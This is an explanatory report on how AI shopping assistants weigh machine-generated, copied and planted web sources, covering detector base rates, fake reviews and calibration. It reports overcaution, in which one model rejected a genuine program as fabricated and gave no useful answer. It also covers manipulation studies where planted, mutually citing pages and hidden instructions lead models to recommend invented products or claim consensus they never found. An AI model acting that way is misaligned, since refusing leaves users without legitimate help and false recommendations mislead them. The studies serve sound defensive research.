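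Pangram rated 3,056 of the readable pages, about 16%, as "likely" or "highly likely" AI. The researchers left out another 283 that it rated "possibly AI", because that label might mean mixed authorship or an uncertain result. Copilot had the highest share of flagged sources at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%.

ChatGPT's figure is too low to compare with the overall 16% because it is 765 flagged pages divided by all 10,453 pages that ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers could not extract. If they could read the same share of ChatGPT's sources as of the whole set, about 10% of its readable sources were flagged, and it is doubtful that ChatGPT cited a smaller share of flagged sources than Perplexity. Copilot's much higher share is harder to explain by unreadable pages.

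The 25 most cited sites accounted for only 2.9% of the flagged pages, and most sites with a flagged page had just one, so blocking a short list of bad sites wouldn't solve the problem. Trusting well-known sites wouldn't solve it either, since Pangram flagged 61 of the 520 cited Reddit pages, and assistants often consult Reddit for product advice. The researchers read 200 flagged pages and found none that disclosed the use of AI.

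The 16% figure depends on Pangram's accuracy. Allaham and Diakopoulos first tested it on 200 human-written texts and 200 that recent models wrote from a simple prompt, and it classified all 400 correctly. They then collected 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-generated news. Pangram flagged 72 of these as AI-generated, a miss rate of 31.4%. GPTZero flagged 73, but the two detectors disagreed about 19 articles.

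Judging by the two tests, text generated for a test seems easier to recognise than what websites actually publish. The miss rate is uncertain because it assumes that a machine wrote all 105 articles, which the researchers could not verify. If staff at those sites wrote some of them, Pangram did better than the miss rate suggests. If the miss rate is right, and Pangram wrongly flags 1% of human pages, the true share of machine-generated pages among the readable sources would be about 22%.

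None of the audit's questions concerned shopping. The share for product advice could be higher, since He and Govindan found that websites with mostly machine-generated text sell goods and services more often than other sites do. Many of the audit's citations also came from government sites and scientific publishers, which publish little about products such as cordless vacuums.

### How much of the web is machine-generated

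Estimates for the web as a whole differ widely. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* examined almost half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It used a detector called Open Pangram to look for pages that AI had probably written or substantially edited. The results appear below with those of other studies:

| Work | What was counted | Share flagged |
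|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Web pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Pages in the same sample published since ChatGPT's release | More than a third |
| He and Govindan | Websites with mostly machine-generated text, January to July 2026 | 20.9% |
| He and Govindan | Websites in Bing's results for "how-to" searches, 2025 | 13.6% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Readable pages that four assistants cited | 16% |
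| Spero | Prominent Amazon reviews of best-sellers, 2025 | 3% |

Much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted. Pages from before late 2022 almost certainly weren't written by a chatbot, and they still make up a large part of the web. Excluding them raises Pew Research Center's figure from a tenth to more than a third. ChatGPT often adds the current year to its searches, so an assistant's product sources, such as a list titled "best vacuums 2026", are probably newer than the average page and therefore more likely to be machine-generated.

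The study by He and Govindan counted websites instead of pages, so a small machine-generated blog had the same weight as a large newspaper. It also kept only sites with enough long English prose, about 117,000 of the 1.3 million sampled. This would have excluded a shop with hundreds of brief product descriptions. But its definition of machine-generated was narrower than Pew Research Center's, which also covers human text that a model has heavily edited.

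In January 2026, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 9.35% of .com pages, 4.59% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu or .gov pages. Sellers and most review sites use .com addresses.

The machine-generated share is much lower for reviews than for web pages. Spero's estimate of 3% is close to those of Yelp and the Transparency Company, which both found between 2% and 4% in their own data. The share may be lower partly because a customer gains less from using a chatbot to write 30 words than a publisher does from using one to fill a website. But detectors also miss machine-generated text more often when it is short, and shops delete some suspicious reviews before anyone can count them. Spero looked only at front-page reviews of best-selling products, where a few bought reviews would have to compete with many genuine ones. Lerman and colleagues concluded that they could not estimate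 a total share for Trustpilot.

The agreement among some of these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pew Research Center, Allaham and Diakopoulos, and Spero all relied on Pangram software, and a systematic error in it would affect all three results. Spero's company also gains customers when people believe that machine-generated text is common and that its product can find it. Wordvice sells human editing, so it benefits from doubts about automated tools. He and Govindan used a free detector and also estimated that the share of machine-generated sites rose, from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in 2026, which makes it hard to dismiss the growth as a vendor's invention.

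### What a flag is worth

Prevalence matters to a single flag because of the base rate, the share of machine-generated texts in the pool before a detector has looked at any of them. If b is the base rate, c the share of machine-generated texts that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, the probability that a flagged text is machine-generated is

(c × b) ÷ (c × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a detector catches 68.6% of machine-generated pages, as Pangram did with the 105 news articles, and wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages. If 1,600 of 10,000 pages (16%) are machine-generated, the detector flags 1,098 of them and misses 502. It also flags 84 of the 8,400 human-written pages. So 1,098 of the 1,182 flagged pages, or 93%, are machine-generated.

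With a base rate of 3%, the same detector has far fewer machine-generated pages to find. It flags 206 of them along with 97 human pages, so a flag is right only 68% of the time. If the false positive rate is 5%, it flags 485 human pages, and a flag is right only 30% of the time.

| Base rate | False positive rate | Chance that a flagged text is machine-generated | Chance that an unflagged text is machine-generated |
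|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 68% | 1% |
| 3% | 5% | 30% | 1% |
| 16% | 1% | 93% | 5.7% |
| 16% | 5% | 72% | 5.9% |
| 35% | 1% | 97% | 15% |

The last column is relevant when an assistant wants to reassure the user about an unflagged page. At a base rate of 35%, roughly what Pew Research Center found for recent pages, about one in seven unflagged pages would still be machine-generated. As machine-generated text becomes more common, a flag is more likely to be correct, but an unflagged page is also more likely to be machine-generated.

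Vendors and their critics disagree most about the false positive rate. According to Allaham and Diakopoulos, the makers of Pangram and GPTZero put it at roughly 1 in 10,000. If that held for reviews, a flag would be right more than 99% of the time even if only 3% of reviews were machine-generated. The 200 human texts that both detectors classified correctly are consistent with the claim but too few to confirm it, since a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would still classify all 200 correctly about 13% of the time. In Pew Research Center's data, Open Pangram flagged 1.09% of .com pages from January 2021, before ChatGPT, when few people could have used a language model to write one. This suggests a false positive rate near 1% for ordinary web pages, at least for that version of the software.

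In the vacuum example, a flag on one of the four similar lists would be fairly strong evidence that the list was machine-generated. The pages are long, the topic is commercial and the base rate for recent lists is probably well above 3%. Flags on the other three would add little, because a detector that misjudges one text will usually misjudge a near copy in the same way.

Suppose that 12 of the 400 buyer reviews of model A, or 3%, are machine-generated. A detector with a catch rate of 68.6% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag about 8 of these and about 19 human-written ones, so most of the flagged buyers would have done nothing wrong. The flags would also not reliably show that the product had any machine-generated reviews, since 400 human-written reviews would produce about 20 flags.

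If the seller had instead bought 100 machine-generated reviews, the detector would flag about 84 of the 400. Even if it caught only a third of the machine-generated reviews because they were short, it would flag about 48, more than twice as many as expected from honest buyers. The assistant still couldn't say which reviews were machine-generated, but it would have good reason to doubt the average rating.

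## How much weight suspect and repeated sources deserve

An assistant that doubts a source still has to decide how much weight to give it. In the vacuum example, this matters most for the five lists that put model A first. Four of them may be a single opinion or an advertisement, even though the lists look like five separate opinions.

### When advice rests on a source

Advice rests on a source if, without it, the assistant would recommend something else or state a different level of confidence. An assistant can rely on a page without citing it, so its citations may not include every source its advice rests on.

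When several sources repeat each other and probably share an origin, the assistant should leave them all out at once to test whether its advice rests on them. Suppose it recommends model A because of the four similar lists. Leaving out any one list might not change the recommendation, because the other three could lead to the same answer. The advice would then seem to rest on none of them, even though leaving out all four might change it.

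### Counting origins instead of pages

Sources are independent if their errors do not come from a common origin. Two laboratories that each run a vacuum until its battery dies would both get the run time wrong only if they made separate mistakes, whereas two websites that copy the same press release will also copy any error in it.

The effect on the advice is easiest to see with odds. Start from even odds that model A is a better purchase than model B. Suppose that an honest, independent list is twice as likely to put model A first if A really is better than if B is. Each such list then doubles the odds for model A, and five of them give

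2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, or 32 to 1.

This multiplication is valid only if the lists are independent. If the ranking in the four similar lists came from one honest writer, the second, third and fourth would have repeated the first whether or not it was right. The four lists together double the odds once, the fifth doubles them again, and the result is 4 to 1. If the seller of model A planted the four lists, the seller would have praised it in them however bad it was, so they leave the odds unchanged and the fifth list alone gives 2 to 1.

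Now suppose that the laboratory's result is six times as likely if model B is better than if model A is. It divides the odds for model A by six:

| How the assistant treats the four similar lists | Odds for model A from all five lists | Odds after the laboratory test | Chance that model A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent opinions | 32 to 1 | 16 to 3 | 84% |
| One honest opinion, repeated | 4 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
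| The seller's advertising | 2 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

The factors of two and six are invented, and the percentages depend on them. But an assistant that counted every list separately would recommend model A unless the laboratory test favoured model B by more than 32 to 1, which is a high threshold for a single test.

The table also shows what the advice rests on. An assistant that counts the lists as four independent opinions recommends model A. It would recommend model B without them, so its advice rests on the lists. An assistant that counts them as one honest opinion recommends model B either way, but the lists lower its confidence from 75% to 60%, so its confidence rests on them. An assistant that gives them no weight would answer the same way without them, so its advice doesn't rest on the lists even though it has read them.

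In practice the assistant rarely knows who is behind a list. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the seller planted the four lists and a 50% chance that they repeat one honest writer. It might seem fair to split the difference and multiply the odds by 1.5, but that is too generous. Say that the honest writer would put model A first with a probability of 2/3 if A is better and 1/3 if B is, while the seller would always do so. The chance of seeing four lists that favour model A is then

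- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 5/6 if model A is better
- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 2/3 if model B is better

The ratio of these chances is 1.25, which leaves model A with a 29% chance of being better once the assistant includes the fifth list and the laboratory test. The ratio is below 1.5 because a seller always praises its own product and an honest writer only sometimes does, so praise makes it more likely that the seller wrote the list.

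The calculation requires the probability that the seller was behind the lists. A detector's flag, even once converted into a probability, is only evidence that a machine wrote them. The shared wording, or the ownership of the four websites, may be better evidence of the seller's involvement.

### What 400 reviews are worth

Reviews can share errors even when nobody copies. A card in the box may offer a voucher for five stars, or early praise may influence later buyers. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two reviews, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of n reviews is then only as precise as the average of

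n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent reviews. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size. It follows from how errors add up. If the error of a single rating has variance s², the average of n independent ratings has variance s²/n. If every rating also shares part of its error with the n − 1 others, the variance grows to s²/n × (1 + (n − 1) × r). The effective sample size is the number of independent ratings that would give the same variance.

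If r is 0.05, the 400 reviews of model A are worth about 19 independent ones. More reviews would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/r, which is 20 here. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, 400 independent reviews would give the average to within about 0.1 stars, but 19 would give it only to within about 0.5. Averages of 4.5 for one vacuum and 4.2 for another would then be weak evidence about which is better. The 0.05 is an assumption, and an assistant can't determine the true correlation from a product page. If r is 1, the formula counts four identical lists as exactly one, as in the odds calculation.

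Using a smaller effective sample size allows for more random error but doesn't correct bias. If 300 honest buyers gave model A an average of 4.0 stars and the seller bought another 100 five-star reviews, the displayed average would be 4.25. An assistant that treated this average as less precise would still start from 4.25 instead of 4.0.

A claim of popularity can also influence an assistant, even when no reviews support it. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to choose the product that best fitted a shopper's request. Each alternative missed one secondary requirement. When the researchers added a claim of high sales to one of the alternatives, the share of correct choices fell by at least 18.5 percentage points in every model.

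The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are now old. In a parallel test on job applicants, GPT-4o almost completely resisted misleading additions once the best candidate was clearly better than the rest. Sales claims therefore probably do the most harm when two products are close in quality, which is also when a buyer most needs advice.

### Summaries that repeat the praise

The user, and sometimes the assistant, may see the 400 reviews only as an automatic summary. In a preliminary draft, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) found that summaries on Amazon gave fake reviews disproportionate weight instead of diluting them among the many genuine ones.

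According to their account of Amazon's system, software first picks out keywords that many reviews mention, such as "suction" or "easy to use". It then checks whether the reviews mentioning each one are favourable, and a small language model turns the results into a paragraph. A review that mentions none of the keywords has almost no influence. People paid to praise a product they don't know tend to write about its general merits, so their reviews resemble each other and contain more of the common keywords.

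Zhai and Ching tested this on reviews from earlier research. They counted a review as fake if it gave five stars, the seller was known to have bought reviews, and the earlier research had identified the reviewer as fake. Fake reviews mentioned an average of 0.40 keywords from Amazon's summaries, compared with 0.21 for authentic reviews and 0.26 for authentic five-star reviews. At those rates, if 100 of model A's 400 reviews were fake, they would make up 25% of the reviews but about 39% of the keyword mentions.

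They also collected 16,851 products from Amazon and compared those with suspicious reviews to others on the same page of search results. Even with similar star ratings, the suspicious products had more favourable summaries. When GPT-4.1 estimated how good each product would seem to someone who had read only its summary, the difference was about a tenth of a star. After Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023, the sales ranks of suspicious products improved by about 20% relative to others.

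The product comparison is weaker evidence than the keyword counts because it relies on grades from RateBud, a commercial site that rates how credible a product's reviews are. RateBud considers the review text, so repetitive reviews may have caused some of the low grades. If so, part of the pattern would come from the grading method itself.

Zhai and Ching also compared products that Amazon sells itself, which rarely have fake reviews, with products from other sellers. The difference in how favourable the summaries were disappeared above about $100. Sellers usually refund fake reviewers the purchase price, so fake reviews cost them more for expensive products. A $180 vacuum may therefore be less affected by fake reviews than a $30 gadget.

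Tripadvisor's summaries also seem to lean positive. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared the summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. Software that scores the tone of a text from −1 to +1 gave the summaries an average of 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with about 2.5 to 3 stars and for those with few reviews.

Some of the gap may arise because Tripadvisor's summaries report the most common themes and so leave out rarer complaints. By contrast, the older models that Alessa and colleagues tested on Amazon reviews more often turned positive reviews neutral.

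A summary adds no evidence to the reviews it condenses. If an assistant reads a shop's summary, the reviews it is based on and a "best vacuums" list compiled from the same star ratings, all three sources reflect the opinions of the same group of buyers.

### Whether assistants notice copies

Journalists count a news agency's story as one source, however many newspapers print it. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether language models do the same. They invented people, made false claims about them, and asked four models whether each claim was true after showing them one or more news reports. The models could not check the claims against memory, much as an assistant can't when it meets an unfamiliar brand. The table shows how often they accepted 80 false claims:

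| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4, which are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, treated copies as confirmation, and the note that the reports had one source made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after a single report. Exact copies did not significantly affect Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with the note it rejected every claim or gave no verdict. But it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. All four models are old or small by the standards of current assistants, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

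The copies misled the small models mainly when they appeared to come from different outlets. With three copies from a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Models also seem to give too little weight to an outlet's reliability. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports only a weak connection between a source's reliability and how much it changed a model's belief.

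One remedy is to group the copies and show the model only one report from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this with phi4 by inserting claims into 15,084 real news articles and using software to find the copies. The share of false claims phi4 accepted fell from about 60% to 9%. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 10 points for Llama 3.2.

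Reworded copies are harder to find. Software that compares wording detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites produced by three language models. A second method, which checks whether a report adds any new names of people, places or organisations, detected most of these rewrites, but only 17% of the real articles that drew on the same source in less mechanical ways. It might also do worse on product pages, because honest reviews of cordless vacuums mention the same few brands.

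### Synthetic consensus

Someone can fool an assistant without copying pages, by planting several that appear unrelated and support the same claim, such as a review, a forum thread and a news article, each written separately. Together, these pages form a synthetic consensus. Metales and colleagues treat such collusion as an open problem, since there is no copying for software to find.

China's state broadcaster demonstrated the technique on its annual consumer rights programme in March 2026. Its journalists invented a smart bracelet called Apollo-9, with "quantum-entanglement sensors", and used a generative engine optimisation service to publish more than a dozen promotional articles about it. Within hours, two mainstream AI models recommended the bracelet (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*). If each article had doubled the odds, as an honest, independent list would,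 twelve would have produced odds of 4,096 to 1 in favour of the invented bracelet.

ByteDance said such systems did not affect its chatbot, Doubao, and Alibaba said the same about the core reasoning of its Qwen model. According to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), some users still received the recommendation a day after the broadcast, though most chatbots later said the bracelet was not real. By then, anyone searching for the bracelet would have found news stories about the hoax, whereas a seller who plants articles about a mediocre vacuum gets no such publicity.

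A demonstration can't show how often the method works. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured this with a test called SearchGEO. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer software that invited a recommendation. They had 13 models answer each question seven times, once with ordinary search results and six times with results that promoted an invented product or service. That made 308 cases per model, 264 of them manipulated. The researchers inserted the planted pages into stored search results, so none went onto the real web.

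None of the models recommended an invented product when the results were clean. With manipulated results, the share of recommendations ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The type of manipulation also made a large difference:

| Planted material | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the assistant | 0.3% | 2.3% |
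| Hidden false facts | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A misleading extract in the search results | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that poses as an authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three apparently unrelated pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

The models had largely learned to resist hidden commands but were much worse at resisting false evidence, which contains nothing that looks like an attack. For questions about consumer software, such as password managers, three pages that cited one another misled the models in 65.7% of cases.

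To find out what made agreement persuasive, Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted pages for Gemini 3 Flash. It recommended the invented product in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two distinct sources and 77% with three. Repeating a single source up to three times made little difference, which fits what Metales and colleagues found about copies from one outlet. Models can discount repeated copies of a source, but they give extra weight to each new source that looks different, and a seller can produce such sources cheaply.

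Planted pages can also influence an answer even when they don't get a product recommended. When three pages that cited one another failed to get the invented product recommended, the answer still moved clearly towards it in 15% of cases, for example by presenting it as one reasonable option. Asking the assistant to check its own work may not reveal this. Models rated the credibility of their own misled answers about consumer software at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate model that did not know about the manipulation rated the same answers 0.30.

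The two most resistant models seem to have succeeded for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly flagged some pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched less than most models and seems to have relied on its training data. That is a good defence against invented brands, but it would not help with a real vacuum released after the training ended.

### How far the results carry over

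A model's resistance in SearchGEO predicts little about how it would do elsewhere. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) tested 12 models on 225 real products, mostly in Chinese. They took genuine search results and replaced the main brand in the top three pages with an invented one. The models then recommended the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was never fooled in SearchGEO, recommended it in 49.8% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash, the most easily fooled model in SearchGEO, was the most resistant here.

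The difference probably comes from the pages. In SearchGEO, the planted pages were new texts that often made bold claims, and a model could search again. Luo and Chen gave the models no chance to look further and changed only the brand in otherwise genuine pages, so a model that is good at spotting suspicious writing would find little. The models did better with products whose real brands they knew well. The average rate was 30% for home appliances, which include vacuum cleaners, and 82% for restaurants.

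A single altered page could be enough to get the invented brand recommended if it was the top result. The two most vulnerable models recommended the brand in 27% of such cases. When the page ranked lower, the rate across the six openly available models was 1% to 4%. More than half of the top results came from forums, blogs and other sites where anyone can post.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that the position of three planted pages made no significant difference to Gemini 3 Flash. In separate work on citations, Chen and Koudas also found that order did not affect Gemini's model, though it did affect ChatGPT's.

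Luo and Chen also found that misled answers were 1.5 to 11 times as likely as others to contain phrases that suggest popularity. Some referred to "community discussion" that appeared nowhere in the altered pages. An assistant can therefore add to a false consensus by describing agreement it has not found.

Both tests used invented brands, whereas model A in the vacuum example exists and has real buyers. An assistant can't dismiss it as unknown, so planted lists recommending it may be harder to resist. But the harm is usually smaller, since the user still receives a vacuum cleaner.

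### Warnings, filters and too much suspicion

Developers can try to make an assistant more careful through its instructions. Chen and colleagues gave three models a defensive prompt that told them to rank evidence by quality, look for two or three independent sources and treat web pages as potentially hostile. The prompt reduced the share of manipulated cases that ended in a recommendation from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. Tang, Zhang and colleagues' warning about misleading cues also helped. With it, a false sales claim lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points instead of 19.5.

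The defensive prompt did not help Gemini 3 Flash against pages that cited one another, where the rate rose slightly, from 65.9% to 68.2%. An instruction to find several independent sources is weak here because three planted pages appear to satisfy it. In Luo and Chen's test, a prompt that urged scepticism raised the share of fooled answers by an average of 24 percentage points among the commercial models, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also found that two small models were fooled more often when they reasoned before answering, apparently because their reasoning led them to accept the false recommendation.

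Stricter measures can cause over-rejection, where an assistant dismisses genuine products or honest sources. The odds calculation shows that this can do as much harm as gullibility. If the four similar lists came from four independent testers, the correct chance for model A would be 84%, but an assistant that dismissed them as advertising would put it at 25% and recommend the wrong vacuum with some confidence.

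Luo and Chen tried two filters that relied on consensus to block fake brands. The filters blocked many of them but also suppressed between 52% and 79% of legitimate recommendations. A gentler method, which moved more credible pages up the list, helped every model but removed only about a sixth of the fakes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted every manipulation in SearchGEO, also gives the clearest example of over-rejection. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked for help with ten tasks that involved installing an add-on for OpenClaw, a real program that runs AI agents. The search results were genuine, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When the researchers planted three pages in favour of an invented add-on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every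 time, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the add-on every time and supplied the command to install it.

The test was small, and the problem seems to have been narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not wrongly reject any of eight other developer tools. Chen and colleagues also made four of the OpenClaw tasks less risky, for example by asking for a summary of flight prices instead of automatic bookings. The model then stopped denying that the program was genuine, though it still usually gave no useful answer.

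Some extra caution is reasonable when a mistake could put malware on a user's computer. The same suspicion would be harder to justify for vacuums, because a user can return a bad one. It would also mostly affect new brands, since an honest company with a good vacuum and few reviews can look much like a fake one.

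## How sure the assistant should be when its sources are suspect

After weighing its sources, the assistant in the vacuum example might estimate a 29% chance that model A is better and recommend model B. It then has to word a recommendation that has more than a one in four chance of being wrong.

### Measuring calibration

An assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the recommendations it makes with 70% confidence should be correct. A single answer can't show whether an assistant is well calibrated, because calibration is a property of many answers.

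Suppose an assistant makes ten product recommendations. It states 90% confidence in five of them, and four of those are right. It states 60% in the other five, and two of those are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups with similar stated confidence. It then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

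ECE = 5/10 × |0.90 − 0.80| + 5/10 × |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.15

The assistant's confidence is off by 15 percentage points on average.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If the assistant had stated 60% for all ten recommendations, its ECE would be 0, because six of the ten were right. But users would have no way to tell the safer recommendations from the riskier ones. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), penalises this failure to distinguish them. Lower scores are better, and the original assistant scores 0.225, while the one that always states 60% scores 0.24. Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.71 for the original assistant and 0.5, the same as chance, for the one that always states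 60%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure, partly because ECE depends on how many groups the researcher chooses.

### Three doubts in one hedge

If an assistant writes that model B "may be a good choice", the user can't tell what the assistant is unsure about. The battery might not last as long as the answer claims, another vacuum might suit the user better, or the reviews might be dishonest.

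These doubts often vary independently. The assistant could be 95% sure of the run time the laboratory measured, 71% sure that model B is the better purchase, and almost certain that four of the five lists have a common origin. A planted list can give model A's weight correctly, and honest forum members can disagree because some have carpets and others have hard floors.

Doubt about the sources can make the assistant more confident in its recommendation. With the odds used earlier, its confidence in model B rises from 60% to 75% if it learns that the four similar lists are the seller's advertising rather than one honest opinion. An assistant that hedged more whenever it found suspicious pages would be making a mistake here.

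A vague hedge also leaves the user unsure what to do, because each doubt calls for a different response. If the assistant doubts a battery figure, the user can easily look it up. If it doubts its choice of product, the user needs to think more about carpets and noise, and if it doubts the reviews, the user has reason to consult another kind of source.

### What counts as a correct recommendation

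Calibration requires someone to decide which answers were right. This is simple enough for a battery's run time but much harder for "the best cordless vacuum under $200", since the best one for a small flat may be poor for a house with two dogs. Earlier work cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that estimates of a model's uncertainty can get worse when a question has several valid answers, as most shopping questions do.

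Even checking whether a recommended product exists can be difficult. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models to recommend films, local businesses and toys without searching, and counted an item as correct if it appeared in the relevant catalogue. The estimated share of toys missing from the Amazon catalogue varied more than tenfold depending on which software matched the names. Ravikumar had to check the matching methods against 201 human judgements to choose one.

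Several outcomes can stand in for correctness, though each measures something slightly different:

| Stand-in | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by an independent laboratory | Performance under test conditions | The laboratory may value suction where the buyer values quiet |
| Return rate | How often buyers were unhappy enough to send the product back | People often keep a mediocre product to avoid the trouble |
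| The buyer's satisfaction after some months | Whether the purchase worked out for that person | The buyer never tried the alternative |
| Invented products with a known best option | Whether the assistant applied the stated requirements | Real products rarely differ so neatly |

Tang and colleagues used the last approach, giving each alternative product a fixed shortcoming. This approach is the easiest to grade but the least like real shopping.

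For vacuum cleaners, a laboratory ranking is probably the best available stand-in for the right answer. The assistant must not have read the test it is scored against, or it could score perfectly by copying. A statement like "70% sure that model B is better" could then be tested, because it would mean that in about 70% of such cases, a laboratory whose results the assistant had not seen would also prefer the recommended product.

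### What misleading text does to confidence

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied how a model's confidence changes when some of the text it retrieves is wrong or useless. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 2,550 factual questions from four public collections. Each model read passages retrieved from Wikipedia, then gave an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was above 0.4 for every model with both search methods, and reached 0.58 in the worst case. They cite earlier research that treats anything above 0.25 as unsatisfactory.

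To find the cause, they controlled what the models read. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three kinds of unhelpful passage: some supported a wrong answer, some were on topic but didn't contain the answer, and some were about something else entirely. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the four collections, were:

| What the model read | ECE |
|---|---|
| One correct passage | 0.09 |
| The correct passage and two on-topic but unhelpful ones | 0.14 |
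| The correct passage and two unrelated ones | 0.16 |
| The correct passage and two that supported a wrong answer | 0.45 to 0.53, depending on the order |
| Only passages that supported a wrong answer | 0.78 |

A second model showed the same pattern, with its ECE rising from 0.11 to about 0.5 when other passages contradicted the correct one. Both models picked one of the answers and, on average, stated nearly the same confidence as they had with only the correct passage.

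More surprisingly, the unhelpful passages made the models more confident, even though they contained no evidence. If browsing assistants share this weakness, a seller could make their advice sound surer by adding pages to the search results. But the test used factual questions with one short answer, and the models were far weaker than those that run today's assistants.

### Newer and larger models

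Some newer models judge their own answers much better, but they vary widely. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions without web access. A model that guessed among the four options and stated 25% each time would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367, despite being one of Google's more recent models at the time.

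Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six companies' flagship models on a task closer to web research. Each model answered 41 questions three times each by searching a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder contained many irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98%, but only 81% were right. For Anthropic's Fable 5, confidence in its most confident answers was 94%, and 89% were right. The gap was wider in the next confidence band down, where its confidence was about 85% and 65% of answers were right, though this band has only 26 answers.

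Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80% or more. The original software had marked some correct answers as wrong, and when Sánchez provisionally corrected the grading, the share fell to about half. The exact share is uncertain, but confident mistakes are still common in strong models.

The documents in that folder were mostly a distraction, whereas planted pages are written to deceive. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested deception with invented worlds of thousands of linked articles, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. Shah and Ozgur put one false article at the top of the first search results and left all the true ones in place. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, while its stated confidence stayed high. In one case, GPT-4o read only the false article and repeated its figure with 90% confidence.

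People who used the same search tool on a sample of 50 questions answered 93% correctly despite the false article, so the tool could find the evidence needed. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better. The nearest evidence on somewhat newer models comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that misled models overrated their own answers. *DualStake* (2026) proposes that research agents track their confidence at each search step, and notes that few studies have examined calibration in such agents.

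### Why memory is a poor refuge

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for a model that reads unreliable text. If passages contradict each other, the model should answer from what it learned in training, with the confidence it would have had without any passages. It should ignore irrelevant passages. If no passage helps, it should again answer from its training.

The first rule assumes that a model that can't tell which passage is right is only guessing when it picks one, so it should not sound sure. Instructing the models to follow the rules lowered the average ECE of all four, and training on the rules lowered it further. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a contradictory passage may be correct and that memory may be out of date. They defend the rule as a cautious way to set confidence, not as the best way to find the truth.

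Under the rule on contradictions, an assistant giving product advice would have to disregard both the laboratory test and the lists, even though it has good reason to trust the laboratory more. Any seller could then get a bad test result disregarded by publishing a page that contradicted it.

Memory also doesn't help a model with a vacuum released after its training ended. Shah and Ozgur created a similar situation in their invented worlds by removing every question that GPT-5 could reliably answer without searching. A model that relied on memory there would fail almost every time, whereas the human volunteers succeeded by comparing articles.

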